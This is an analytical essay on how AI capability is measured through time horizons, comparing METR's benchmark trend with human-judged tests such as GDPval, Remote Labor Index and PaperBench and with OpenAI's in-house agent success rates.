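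Even without rubrics, the benefits of training on checkable tasks may also spread to other tasks. A model that has learned to notice its own errors in mathematics might notice them in a business plan. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), Huan and colleagues trained one open model on mathematics alone in two ways. Reinforcement learning improved its results in other areas, while training it to imitate worked solutions often damaged its other abilities. This is evidence that gains can spread, although the other areas also had answer keys or automatic checks.

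The maintainers' reviews described earlier are more direct evidence, because they covered code quality, which the tests did not measure. Code quality improved in Claude Sonnet 4.5 but lagged in GPT-5. Gains on automatically checkable tasks can therefore spread to other skills but do not always, and whether they do may depend on what else a company trains for. According to Newsroom America, METR's November 2026 update found models weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding.

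On this evidence, checkable and uncheckable work seem unlikely to be completely separate, and training on checkable work alone seems unlikely to keep the gap between them stable. The results do not provide a value for s. A reasonable guess is that the doubling time for uncheckable work falls between the recent one and the older one, though growth could be faster if companies find good training rewards for judgment.

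### Witkin's objection

Witkin rejects extending the trend to work that can't be checked automatically, but his criticism is much broader. He argues that we can learn "almost nothing" about automation from METR's graph, and he finds it hard to say what, if anything, of substance it shows. His reasons concern the tasks, possible memorisation and the human baselines.

On the messier half of METR's tasks, no model in the original data succeeded more than 30% of the time. Witkin argues that METR should have made this its main result, since those tasks are closer to real work. But success rates were low partly because the messier tasks were also longer, and success rates were rising about as fast on the messier half as on the cleaner half.

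Witkin also notes that about 34% of all HCAST tasks have public solutions, which models may have seen in training. He could identify 35 of the 46 task families in the time-horizon paper. Eleven of those had public solutions, and another ten had public tasks. This is a more serious problem for the trend, because newer models might remember more of what they have read. However, the counts don't show how much this exposure raised any score.

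He criticizes the baselines because METR recruited people mainly through its employees' professional networks, ended up with about three successful attempts per task, and paid by the hour, which rewards slow work. But METR also paid bonuses for speed. On a task that took two hours on average, someone earning $100 an hour would gain $100 by working an extra hour but could lose a $200 bonus for being the fastest. Even if all the human times were off by a similar factor, the doubling time would not change.

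METR's own claims are narrower than the ones Witkin attacks. Its January note says that many people overstate the precision of its measurements and draw conclusions that the evidence does not fully support. METR writes that a 50% horizon of a given length does not mean people can delegate all shorter tasks to AI, since some work is worth automating only at success rates above 98%, particularly if errors are hard to detect. It adds that doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation, because the remaining failures may be more complex and take people longer to fix. METR still holds that time horizons show how fast AI is improving on software and research tasks.

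Witkin is right that the graph cannot support a forecast for knowledge work as a whole, but "almost nothing" is too strong. Much paid work includes checkable tasks, and the graph is informative about those. It also shows that progress on them has not stalled.

### Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks

The difference between checkable and uncheckable work affects how to read METR's estimate of the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff examined internal data at Anthropic to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times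 as fast.

The main published evidence is the 1.9-fold speed-up in the benchmark index mentioned earlier (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributes most of the current acceleration to the use of AI in research. Infobae reports METR's estimate as around 80%, with great uncertainty.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors, less than a year away. He also quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thinks Anthropic has crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" set in its own safety policy.

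METR gives three reasons its estimate may be too high: its caveat about verifiable tasks, causes of progress besides AI, and unusually slow growth at Anthropic in the earlier period. It also gives reasons the estimate might be too low, including that growth in the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects. METR is also uncertain what the acceleration means for broader and less well-specified tasks. Outsiders cannot resolve this uncertainty from the report, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

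The caveat about verifiable tasks could matter a great deal. Suppose the horizon on well-specified tasks starts doubling every two months instead of every four, while the horizon on other work keeps doubling every four months. The first would grow 64-fold in a year and the second eightfold, so the ratio between them would grow by a factor of eight.

Research at an AI company includes both kinds of work, and the slower kind can limit overall progress. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff with access to the most capable internal model estimate they are about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, and they are far above its estimate for the company. The two numbers could both be roughly right if the staff were thinking mainly of the tasks that AI speeds up. For example,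 if 55% of the work went 12 times as fast and the other 45% did not change, research as a whole would go twice as fast. Even if the first part took no time at all, research would go only 2.2 times as fast. Any further speedup would have to come from the remaining 45%, and if that consists largely of choosing directions and judging results, the benchmark index provides little information about how soon that speedup will happen.

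## Results on work judged by people

In a judgment task, such as choosing a research direction, experts have to assess success, and clear feedback comes slowly or not at all. METR's update of 20 November 2026 includes such tasks, as well as longer tasks than its earlier suite had. Other researchers have asked professionals to compare AI work with their peers' work, or to decide whether a client would accept the AI work. The same model can look close to an expert in one of these tests and almost useless in another.

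### Tasks that take a working week

Kinniment and colleagues added the longer tasks to a suite that had mostly become too easy for the best models. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is still around 3.6 months.

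That result roughly matches the trend in the older measurements. If the frontier time horizon had doubled every 3.6 months from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026, it would have reached about 45 hours by September, when OpenAI released Astra. Because the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 is wide, the projected figure could be anywhere from 20 to 250 hours.

The human times for the new tasks are at least partly estimates because measuring them is expensive. In METR's original suite, about half the attempts at the longer tasks failed, so three successful baselines took about six attempts. At that rate, a 40-hour task would take 240 hours of skilled work, or $24,000 at an illustrative $100 an hour. Thirty such tasks would cost $720,000, and METR would also have to find people willing to spend a week on a test they might fail.

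Errors in experts' time estimates directly affect the measured horizon. If an expert estimates 40 hours for a task that would really take 20, the measured horizon of a model that can only just complete it will be twice as long as it should be, which looks like 3.6 months of progress. The engineers who estimated times for SWE-bench Verified tasks set them too low. Finding out whether the estimates for week-long tasks are too high or too low would require paying people to complete at least some of those tasks.

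A longer task does not necessarily require more judgment, so success on week-long tasks may only extend the trend for well-specified work. To learn how AI systems perform on other work, METR needed tasks with a different kind of success criterion.

### Designing evaluations

In one of METR's judgment tasks, models design new AI evaluations and METR researchers score them. The task suits an organisation with limited access to outside experts, because METR's own staff design evaluations professionally and can tell whether they would use one. The work also matters for automating AI research, since a laboratory without good evaluations has trouble telling whether it has made an improvement.

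Press accounts of the result conflict. Newsroom America reports that METR employees found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. The same article says newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reach what METR calls "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Faisal, however, reports that no model cleared the bar on judgment-heavy work.

The first two statements are compatible if a design can meet METR's threshold without being useful. It might be coherent, feasible and good enough to discuss in a meeting, yet not be worth building. Faisal's version is harder to reconcile with "borderline above", and that phrase deserves more weight than a paraphrase because it is quoted from METR. The most plausible reading is that the best models were near METR's threshold but had not produced an evaluation that its staff wanted to use.

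A model's rejection rate means little without the rate for human work on the same task, as in METR's code review study. Most ideas for evaluations are probably poor, including those of experienced researchers. If METR staff would find one in five human proposals useful, an equally good model would still have ten proposals in a row rejected 11% of the time.

The two grades show improvement over a year, but a doubling time can't be calculated from them alone because they place models relative to a bar rather than measure a quantity. If "clearly below the bar" means that a model succeeds 10% of the time and "borderline" means 50%, then with β = 0.6 the change is 3.7 doublings of the horizon, or one every 3.3 months. If "clearly below" means 25%, the same change is 1.8 doublings, or one every 6.6 months. Both readings are consistent with the wording of the grades, and the range between them covers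 most of the disagreement about whether judgment lags behind.

### Scoring philosophical arguments

In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and, according to Newsroom America, did worse than humans. METR may have used the same material two months earlier, when it tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks before the model's release (METR, 2026). One of the tasks, Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, draws on a dataset of rated conceptual arguments. Another was a budget version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible.

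Once people have rated a dataset of arguments, a program can compare any model's ratings with theirs. The task therefore tests a model's judgment without new human grading, which helps when testing time is short. METR had ten business days of access to Opus 5.5 for its capability tests, too little time to organise a large new round of expert grading.

The reference ratings limit what such a test can measure. Suppose each person's rating is the argument's true quality plus random error, and two people's ratings correlate at 0.5. A perfect judge's ratings would then correlate at only 0.71 (the square root of 0.5) with either person's. A model that has learned to predict the average opinion could also score higher than an individual expert, who sometimes has an unusual opinion for good reasons. A model scoring below people on such a test is therefore fairly clear evidence of weakness, but a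 higher score would be harder to interpret.

Rating an argument takes much less time than most research work, and a model that rates arguments well may not be able to construct a good one. The result measures performance on a narrow skill, but it doesn't give a time horizon because the tasks don't span a range of lengths over which success could fall.

Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist also cited by Newsroom America, welcomes the more creative evaluations. He was not surprised that models did poorly on open-ended work.

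### Professional work in 44 occupations

The largest test with expert judges is OpenAI's GDPval, which Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues introduced in *GDPval* (2025). Its 1,320 tasks come from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience based the tasks on their own work. For example, a nurse might write a care plan, or an engineer might design a part and explain the design. The average task took an expert about seven hours.

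Another expert in the same occupation compares the AI's work with the professional's, without being told which is which, and says which is better or that they are equally good. The headline score is the share of comparisons in which the AI wins or ties. On the public set of 220 tasks, GPT-4o scored about 12%, GPT-5 scored 38.8% and Claude Opus 4.1 came first with 47.6%. OpenAI later reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83.0% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

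The score more than doubled between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released seven months apart. This is the best evidence that recent progress extends beyond work that a program can score. If training on tests and answer keys had improved only coding and mathematics, the preferences of experts in law and nursing would not have changed so much.

There are reasons to discount the rise somewhat. OpenAI wrote the benchmark, ran its own models on it and published the scores in announcements of those models. Some of the gain could also come from better formatting, because experts see finished documents and slides. In the first results, Claude Opus 4.1 did particularly well on layout and appearance, while GPT-5 was stronger on accuracy. A manager may reasonably care about both, but a wrong number can do more damage than poor design.

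GDPval tasks are also much better specified than most office work. The agent gets a full description and the necessary files and answers in one attempt, and no client changes the request halfway through. When Patwardhan and colleagues shortened the prompts to about 42% of their original length, leaving the model to work out more of the context, GPT-5 did worse. GDPval therefore uses a human judge instead of a program but keeps several of the other features that make METR's original suite unusually clean.

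OpenAI's headline scores average over tasks of all lengths, so they do not show whether success falls as tasks get longer. The tasks have expert completion times, and breaking the scores down by those times would be more useful here than another overall score.

### Complete freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test, built from 240 projects collected from freelancers, including architectural drawings, product animations, games, audio editing and data analysis. The projects took the freelancers a median of 11.5 hours and a mean of 28.9 hours. Each project comes with a brief, the input files and the freelancer's finished work.

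Three evaluators compare each AI submission with the freelancer's work and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good for the purpose. The best agent in the first results, Manus, passed on 2.5% of projects (six of 240), and GPT-5 passed on four. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, later passed on 3.75%, or nine projects.

An increase from six successes to nine could easily be chance, and both numbers are too small to estimate how success depends on project length. The test was nearly impossible for 2025 agents, so it could show that they were far from replacing freelancers but not much about how fast they were getting closer. Mazeika and colleagues also compared agents with each other on each project, and this relative score improved steadily even across agents that almost never passed.

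A low score on human-judged work does not always reflect bad judgment, because many failures had simpler causes. About 18% of submissions had corrupt or unusable files, and about 36% were incomplete, for example a video that lasted seconds instead of minutes. The evaluators judged about 46% to be of poor quality, and a submission could have several of these faults. A program could have caught many of the corrupt files. Agents might overcome some of these failures quickly by learning to use video and design software.

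Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that required a team or conversation with the client. Those would probably have been harder still.

### Unpublished research questions

Human judgment can be stricter for research, because the people who best understand a question may already have spent months on it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished machine learning papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

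Because the papers were unpublished, an agent could not have learned the answers in training. Successful engineering alongside rejected research is what one would expect if judgment lagged behind checkable skills. But there were only two cases, and if authors accepted half of an agent's research projects on average, they would still reject the first two a quarter of the time.

The authors' expertise can also be a drawback, because they know how they answered the question and may see a different approach as a mistake. A fairer comparison would give the same question to human researchers outside the original team, with the same time and computing power, and ask the authors to judge all the results without knowing who produced them. That would be expensive, and the outcome would still depend on the choice of question.

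Expert judgments of research ideas can change once the ideas are carried out. In a 2024 study by Si, Yang and Hashimoto, expert reviewers rated a language model's research ideas as more novel than those of human experts. For *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas from both sources. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours on one randomly assigned idea and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed blind.

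Scores for the AI's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas, and the human ideas scored higher on several measures. The first set of reviewers had relevant expertise but had to predict how the projects would turn out. Evaluators who judge only the proposals may therefore overrate AI research, but waiting for the experiments requires over 100 hours of human work per data point. Evaluators face the same choice with METR's evaluation-design task, because a proposed evaluation that looks good may prove useless once built.

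### One model on three scales

It is tempting to convert these scores into time horizons and add them to METR's chart. METR's method for benchmarks that publish only an overall score makes this easy to try. GPT-5 took both GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, and the table applies the method to its scores, again with β = 0.6 and with every task at the typical length:

| Test | GPT-5's score | Typical human time | Implied 50% horizon |
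|---|---|---|---|
| METR's Time Horizon 1.1 | Fitted task by task | Seconds to more than a day | 3.6 hours |
| GDPval | 38.8% | 7 hours (mean) | 4.1 hours |
| Remote Labor Index | 1.7% | 11.5 hours (median) | 6 minutes |

Converting the results of the two human-judged tests into time horizons gives values that differ by a factor of about 40, but the conversion is not valid. One horizon would suggest that judged work is no harder for GPT-5 than METR's program-scored tasks, and the other that it is far harder. Some of this difference may still be real, because METR expects time horizons across economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude, and the two tests cover different work. GDPval tasks involve many documents and spreadsheets, whereas the freelance projects include a lot of video and 3D design.

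GDPval's main fault is that it measures how often graders prefer an AI's work to a professional's, which doesn't show how often the AI's work is acceptable. Suppose the quality of the AI's work and the professional's work follow the same normal distribution across tasks. The AI will win half the comparisons. If the client's minimum standard is one standard deviation below the average, 84% of the AI's work is acceptable. If it is one standard deviation above, only 16% is. GDPval would give a score of 50% in both cases, but the AI's time horizons would be very different.

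The score also depends on how ties are counted. GPT-5.2's 70.9% includes comparisons that the experts called a draw, and the model won outright in only about half of all comparisons. A draw might count as success for someone who wants to know whether AI can replace a professional, but not for someone looking for an improvement over current practice.

A preference score can also hide the effect of task length. Professionals, like AIs, make more mistakes on longer projects. If both get worse at the same rate, the AI's share of wins stays constant, so the fitted curve is flat and gives no time horizon. METR's suite avoids this problem because its human times leave out failed attempts. This in effect treats humans as always succeeding given enough time, so only the agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer.

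Scoring in the Remote Labor Index is closer to pass or fail, but the passing standard includes a comparison with one particular freelancer's work. A client might accept worse work for a hundredth of the price. Raising or lowering the standard would change the success rate and therefore the horizon, even with the same agent and projects.

Human completion time is also hard to estimate for METR's judgment tasks. A researcher might think of a good evaluation during a walk or fail to find one in a month. Unless evaluators can say how long a competent person needs to reach the required standard, they can't plot a success rate against human time.

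### Disagreement, reputation and cost

Disagreement between human judges also limits a test's precision, whatever scale the test uses. In GDPval, two experts who compared the same pair of submissions agreed 71% of the time. Judges choosing at random would agree half the time, so the experts share some standard, but not a very exact one.

The evaluators in the Remote Labor Index agreed 94.4% of the time on whether a submission passed. This is weak evidence of reliability because almost every submission failed. Two judges who each accepted a random 2.5% of submissions would still agree 95% of the time. A more useful measure would be how often the evaluators agreed on the few submissions that at least one of them accepted.

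Reviewers of research papers also disagree. For the 2021 NeurIPS conference, organisers sent 882 submissions to two separate committees. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) found that the committees disagreed about whether to accept 23% of them, and that about half of the list of accepted papers would have changed if the organisers had run the process again. One committee might therefore reject a paper that another would accept, whether an AI or a person wrote it.

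Averaging over several judges reduces random disagreement. If the scores of two judges have a correlation r, the average score of k judges has a reliability of

r_k = k · r / (1 + (k − 1) · r)

With r = 0.55, about the level for contractors in METR's experiment on its own code, the average of seven contractors would be as consistent as a single maintainer, but not necessarily as accurate. For example, all seven may approve a careful repair to a module that the team plans to delete next month, because none of them knows about the plan.

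Judges can also be influenced by knowing who did the work. Porter and Machery (2024), in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*, told some readers that a poem was by a person and others that it was by an AI. Readers rated poems lower when they believed an AI had written them. GDPval's judges are not told who did the work, but characteristic phrasing or slide layouts may reveal it. The evaluators of the freelance projects had the human work as a reference. Blinding is even harder for research, because the original authors would recognise their own result.

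If a bias of this kind stayed constant, it would mostly affect the level of the scores rather than their trend. But it might change, because people who use AI every day may become better at spotting its style or less bothered by it. Either change would create a trend in the scores even if the models had not changed.

Larger pieces of work take longer to judge. Each GDPval comparison took an expert more than an hour on average. At that rate, grading all the runs of one time-horizon evaluation would take about half a working year. Evaluators usually respond by grading fewer tasks, which leaves wide error bars, or by hiring people with less expertise, which makes the judgments less reliable.

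### Standards that move

To measure a trend, evaluators need the same standard in different years. GDPval partly achieves this by comparing each new model with the same human work. Experts may become stricter over time, but they will often become stricter about both the model's work and the human's. The comparison becomes less relevant once professionals use AI themselves, because a report written without AI in 2025 no longer represents what a professional would give a client in 2027.

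This problem is worse for evaluation design, because METR's staff need tests that current models cannot already pass. A proposal for a set of one-hour coding tasks would have been useful in 2024 but is nearly worthless now. The standard for a useful proposal therefore rises as models improve, and a model could become much better at designing evaluations while its proposals still fell short. The reported move from clearly below the standard to borderline above it is more impressive if METR's staff applied the standard current at the time of each judgment.

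Evaluators can check whether grading standards have drifted by having the same judges grade a mix of old and new submissions, without telling them which are which. If a 2025 submission that once scored 60% now scores 45%, the standard has changed, and evaluators can adjust the new scores. This costs extra and works only when judges can't tell a submission's age from its content, as they could with a design for testing GPT-4o.

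### Rubrics and model judges

Rubrics make grading more consistent by dividing one difficult judgment into many easier ones. *PaperBench* (2025), by Starace, Jaffe and colleagues at OpenAI, tests whether agents can reproduce 20 machine learning papers from scratch. The papers' authors helped to write the rubrics, which contain 8,316 separate requirements in total, such as that the code implements a given method or that the results match the paper's claims.

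Grading one attempt by hand would take an expert tens of hours. A judge based on OpenAI's o3-mini did it for about $66, and its decisions matched human graders' decisions fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.83. F1 combines the share of accepted items that deserved acceptance with the share of deserving items that the judge accepted, and a perfect judge scores 1. The best agent in the original study satisfied 21% of the weighted requirements.

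PaperBench also compares AI and human performance over time, which is rare. On a smaller set of papers, OpenAI's o1 was ahead of machine learning PhDs in the first hours, then made little further progress. The humans overtook it after about a day and reached 41% after 48 hours, against o1's 27%. The models of 2026 are much stronger, but the design is worth copying because it shows how the gap between an agent and a person changes with working time, which a single final score cannot show.

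Such detailed rubrics are possible because the papers already exist. The requirements for a new research question are much harder to list in advance, a problem that also limits rubrics in training.

Model judges can compare finished work even without a detailed rubric. Patwardhan and colleagues built an automatic grader for GDPval that agreed with human experts 66% of the time, compared with 71% between two experts. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people about conversational answers 85% of the time, slightly more often than people agreed with each other. When the researchers reversed the order of the two answers, GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts in only 65% of cases. Evaluators can correct for this by running both orders. A judge's preference for its own style is harder to remove, and it could grow as judges and agents share more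 of their training.

A safer approach is to let a model grade everything and have people grade a sample, which shows how wrong the model is. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues describe a general form of this method in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023):

corrected rate = model's rate on all work + (people's rate − model's rate) on the sample

Suppose an agent produces 1,000 submissions and people would accept 40% of them. If people grade a random 100 without a model judge, the standard error of the estimated acceptance rate is 4.9 percentage points. Adding a judge that wrongly accepts 22% of all submissions and wrongly rejects 4% leaves the standard error at about 5.0 points. A judge that wrongly accepts 5% of all submissions and wrongly rejects none reduces it to about 2.7 points, the same as having people grade more than three times as many submissions.

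An automated grader has to agree closely with experts to replace much human grading, and close agreement is easiest to get on work that can almost be checked automatically. GDPval's grader disagrees with experts about a third of the time. It may still be useful for quick comparisons between versions of a model, but it would do little to reduce the human grading needed to measure a trend. People would also have to grade a new sample for each generation of models, because a grader that accurately judged the obvious mistakes of 2025 models might miss the subtler mistakes of 2026 models.

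## Time horizons on real work inside AI companies

Paid graders are expensive, but AI companies also have records of the work their staff give to agents every day. OpenAI published success rates from such records in September 2026 and updated them in November. According to Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Google DeepMind published a similar chart when it released its Gemini 4 Argon model. The tasks in these records come with the vague requests and unwritten context that benchmark designers try to remove. Naam calculates that time horizons on these tasks are more than 30 times shorter than benchmarks imply.

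### What OpenAI measured

The first report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), covers requests that its research staff made to coding agents between January and July. It counts everyone in the research organisation as a "researcher", including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. Task lengths are estimates of how long a person would take, because nobody wrote the tasks as a test or timed a baseliner on them. An AI classifier decides whether the agent succeeded. OpenAI leaves out tasks with uncertain outcomes and chart points with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

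Success rates generally rose over those months at several task lengths. But over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range involved at least one human intervention, with a one-line hint counted the same as an hour of debugging.

In November, OpenAI reported how often agents finished a task without any human help:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
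| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied widely by type of work. From 1 August to 18 October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 35% of those that involved launching them. A Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), gives rates of 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building the environments in which models train. The lowest rate that OpenAI highlighted was 25%, for tasks involving code that runs finished models.

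Counting only unaided successes matches METR's method, since nobody helps an agent through a METR task. But company staff can step in whenever they like, including when the agent would have recovered alone. Suppose agents finished another 35% of the four-to-eight-hour tasks with help in October, for a total of 70%. The share they could have finished alone is then somewhere between 35% and 70%. With β = 0.6, that range corresponds to a factor of more than five in the time horizon.

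### Naam's comparison

Naam, an author and investor, estimates 80% time horizons of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI estimate is longer than the company's data show directly because Naam adjusts for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and for errors in the agents' tools.

Naam estimates benchmark horizons from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, using the rule of thumb that the horizon doubles with every five points, which comes from models that METR has tested. A model that scores ten points higher than one with a four-hour horizon should therefore have a horizon of 16 hours. He finds that horizons estimated this way are 33 times as long as OpenAI's in-house horizon and 41 times as long as Google's.

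Those multiples imply benchmark horizons of about 8.8 hours for OpenAI and 6.2 hours for Google. Both are longer than the four hours Naam gives for Claude Mythos Preview, the last model on his version of METR's chart, so both estimates depend on the five-point rule holding beyond the models it was derived from.

The OpenAI estimate is at least in line with one by Benjamin Todd, the founder of the nonprofit 80,000 Hours. Todd used Anthropic's internal capability index to estimate that the most powerful models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. If he means a 50% horizon, the 80% horizon would be 5 to 10 hours, since 50% horizons are usually four to six times as long as 80% horizons.

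Direct measurements are not much firmer at this length, as the spread of METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol showed.

Naam also compares the in-house data with *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI would by now complete software tasks that take people months, and finds a difference of more than a hundredfold. The *AI 2027* team has since revised its forecasts, and Naam acknowledges that the team had warned of a possible gap between time horizons on benchmarks and on real work.

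Faisal reports that OpenAI found its models weaker on tasks from its own employees than on the easier, verifiable tasks in METR's original suite. The disagreement is about the gap's size, its cause and whether it is growing.

### Insider hours and outsider hours

METR's human times come mostly from people new to a project, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the project's maintainers in a METR experiment. OpenAI's staff already know the projects they work on, so if the company's estimates describe how long a staff member would take, 16 minutes of work at OpenAI could equal several hours on METR's scale.

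The table shows how much of a 33-fold gap would remain after this correction and how long agents would take to close it if horizons doubled every 3.6 months. Naam mentions a ratio of up to ten.

| Outsider's time divided by insider's time | Remaining gap | Equivalent delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no correction) | 33 times | 18 months |
| 5 | 6.6 times | 10 months |
| 10 | 3.3 times | 6 months |
| 18 | 1.8 times | 3 months |

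The ratio alone could account for 46 to 83% of the gap, counted in doublings. The lower end is more plausible because the issue closest in length to 16 minutes in METR's experiment took a maintainer 20 minutes and had a ratio of about 5.7, which would leave a sixfold gap.

However, the correction might not apply. OpenAI's September report defines a task's length as the estimated time "a human" would take, which could mean a colleague who knows the code or a competent stranger. If it means a stranger, the estimates are already on METR's scale and the full 33-fold gap needs another explanation. OpenAI could settle this by timing some of its staff and some outside contractors on a sample of the tasks.

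### Requests that nobody could fulfil

Some real requests are impossible, or so unclear that even a good agent would produce the wrong thing. Others fail because a tool breaks. METR removes most of these cases from its suite by checking that at least one person can complete each task.

Even a small share of hopeless requests greatly shortens an 80% horizon. The hypothetical agent from earlier, with a 50% horizon of two hours and β = 0.6, has an 80% horizon of 24 minutes. If 10% of its requests are hopeless, it has to succeed at 89% of the others to reach 80% overall, and its 80% horizon falls to 11 minutes. At 15%, it falls to five minutes. At 20%, the agent has no 80% horizon, however capable it is. The 50% horizon is much less sensitive, falling from 120 minutes to 93 when 10% of requests are hopeless.

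Naam is therefore right to adjust for these failures, but his result depends heavily on the size of the adjustment. He appears not to have adjusted his Google figure in the same way, so the 33-fold and 41-fold gaps are not quite comparable.

Applying every correction in full would also be a mistake, because some of them overlap. A request that looks ambiguous to an agent may be clear to a colleague who attended yesterday's meeting. Adjusting for ambiguity and then multiplying by the insider–outsider ratio would therefore count some of the missing context twice.

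Tool failures are different because they limit what an agent can do in practice. They should count in an estimate of how much work OpenAI can delegate, but not in an estimate of the model's capability.

### An AI classifier as the judge

Although this work is real, no person graded most of it. OpenAI calculated its September success rates only for tasks where the classifier could find a definite outcome. The classifier can find clear evidence that a training run crashed, but it may find nothing to show whether a plan for next month's experiments failed. The in-house data therefore also have a selection effect, which probably excludes many of the same kinds of tasks that are missing from METR's original suite.

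The excluded tasks could change the success rate substantially. If the classifier had low confidence in its labels for 30% of tasks and labelled 46% of the rest as successes, the true success rate on all tasks could be anywhere from 32% to 62%, depending on how many of the excluded tasks succeeded.

The classifier can also mislabel the tasks it keeps. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that agents' work sometimes looks finished but contains mistakes that take people considerable time to correct. If the classifier labeled such work a success, the measured time horizon would be too long.

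Random errors in both directions would make an 80% horizon too short. If the classifier mislabels 10% of successes and 10% of failures, the errors cancel out when the true success rate is 50%, but the measured rate reaches 80% only when the true rate is 87.5%. The measured 80% horizon would then be about half as long as it should be.

### Changes in what people delegate

METR gives every model the same tasks, but OpenAI's staff choose what to delegate, and their choices change as the agents improve. OpenAI warns that its figures therefore do not isolate changes in capability, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

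Staff may be delegating harder work. OpenAI observed in September that requests for higher-level and longer tasks were becoming more common. Sorting tasks by length removes part of this effect, but two four-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty. A researcher who once asked only for routine four-hour jobs may now ask for a new training method. Success rates would then rise more slowly than the agents' ability.

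Staff may also learn which tasks agents do well and stop giving them others, which would make progress look faster than it is. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) lists better delegation as a possible cause of the rise since March.

OpenAI sorted its agents' output into types of work using a classification from the research organisation Epoch AI. In January, most of it was research and infrastructure code. By August, every type had grown, notably technical help and the monitoring of training runs, the two tasks with the highest success rates in the November figures.

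Such a shift can raise the average even if the agents don't improve. For example, if a team requests only monitoring (79% success) and code for running models (25% success), and monitoring grows from 30% to 50% of requests, the overall success rate rises from 41% to 52%. Time horizons may also be a poor measure of monitoring, because watching a run for eight hours may be no harder than watching it for two.

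By October, agents were running delegated work for 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, an elevenfold increase. People who delegate that much have less time to write each request carefully, and they probably try more tasks that they do not expect to succeed.

High-level planning was still a minimal share of agents' output in August. Staff told OpenAI they remained better than agents at choosing promising research directions and at judging code, data and scientific writing. Researchers mostly keep the work that depends most on judgment for themselves, so the in-house success rates include very little of it.

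### Whether the gap is growing

Naam argues that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than either the benchmark trend or *AI 2027* would predict, which would be a slope gap. Google's chart covers only one period, so it cannot show a growth rate.

The benchmark trend in this comparison is also somewhat uncertain. Epoch estimates that the best models have gained 14 points a year on its index since late 2024. Naam counts five points as one doubling, so this is a doubling every 4.3 months. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, or one doubling every 3.7 months.

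OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check of the other side. The calculation below places the two groups of tasks at the geometric midpoints of their ranges, 2.8 and 5.7 hours, and draws METR's curve through the two points for each month.

| In-house horizon at OpenAI | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

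In the same data, the 50% horizon grew fairly fast while the 80% horizon grew very slowly. Success improved more on longer tasks than on shorter ones, which flattened the curve of success rate against task length (β fell from 0.69 to 0.46) and put the 80% horizon further below the 50% horizon.

The 50% estimates are more reliable because they lie closer to the data. Estimating the 80% horizon requires extending the curve down to tasks about a tenth as long as those in the shorter group, so small changes in the data change the result a lot. If agents had succeeded at 32% of the longest tasks in October instead of 35%, the calculation would give an 80% horizon of 28 minutes instead of 16, even though the agents had done worse. Success rates on tasks of 10 to 30 minutes are much better evidence for an 80% horizon than this extrapolation. The match with Naam's 16 minutes is partly luck, since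 his figure includes an adjustment that this one lacks.

The level gap also looks smaller at a 50% success rate. In METR's November update, the best models reached a time horizon of a working week. If that is a 50% horizon, it is about 18 times as long as OpenAI's 2.2 hours. A high insider–outsider ratio could explain the whole difference, but a ratio of 5.7 would leave a threefold gap.

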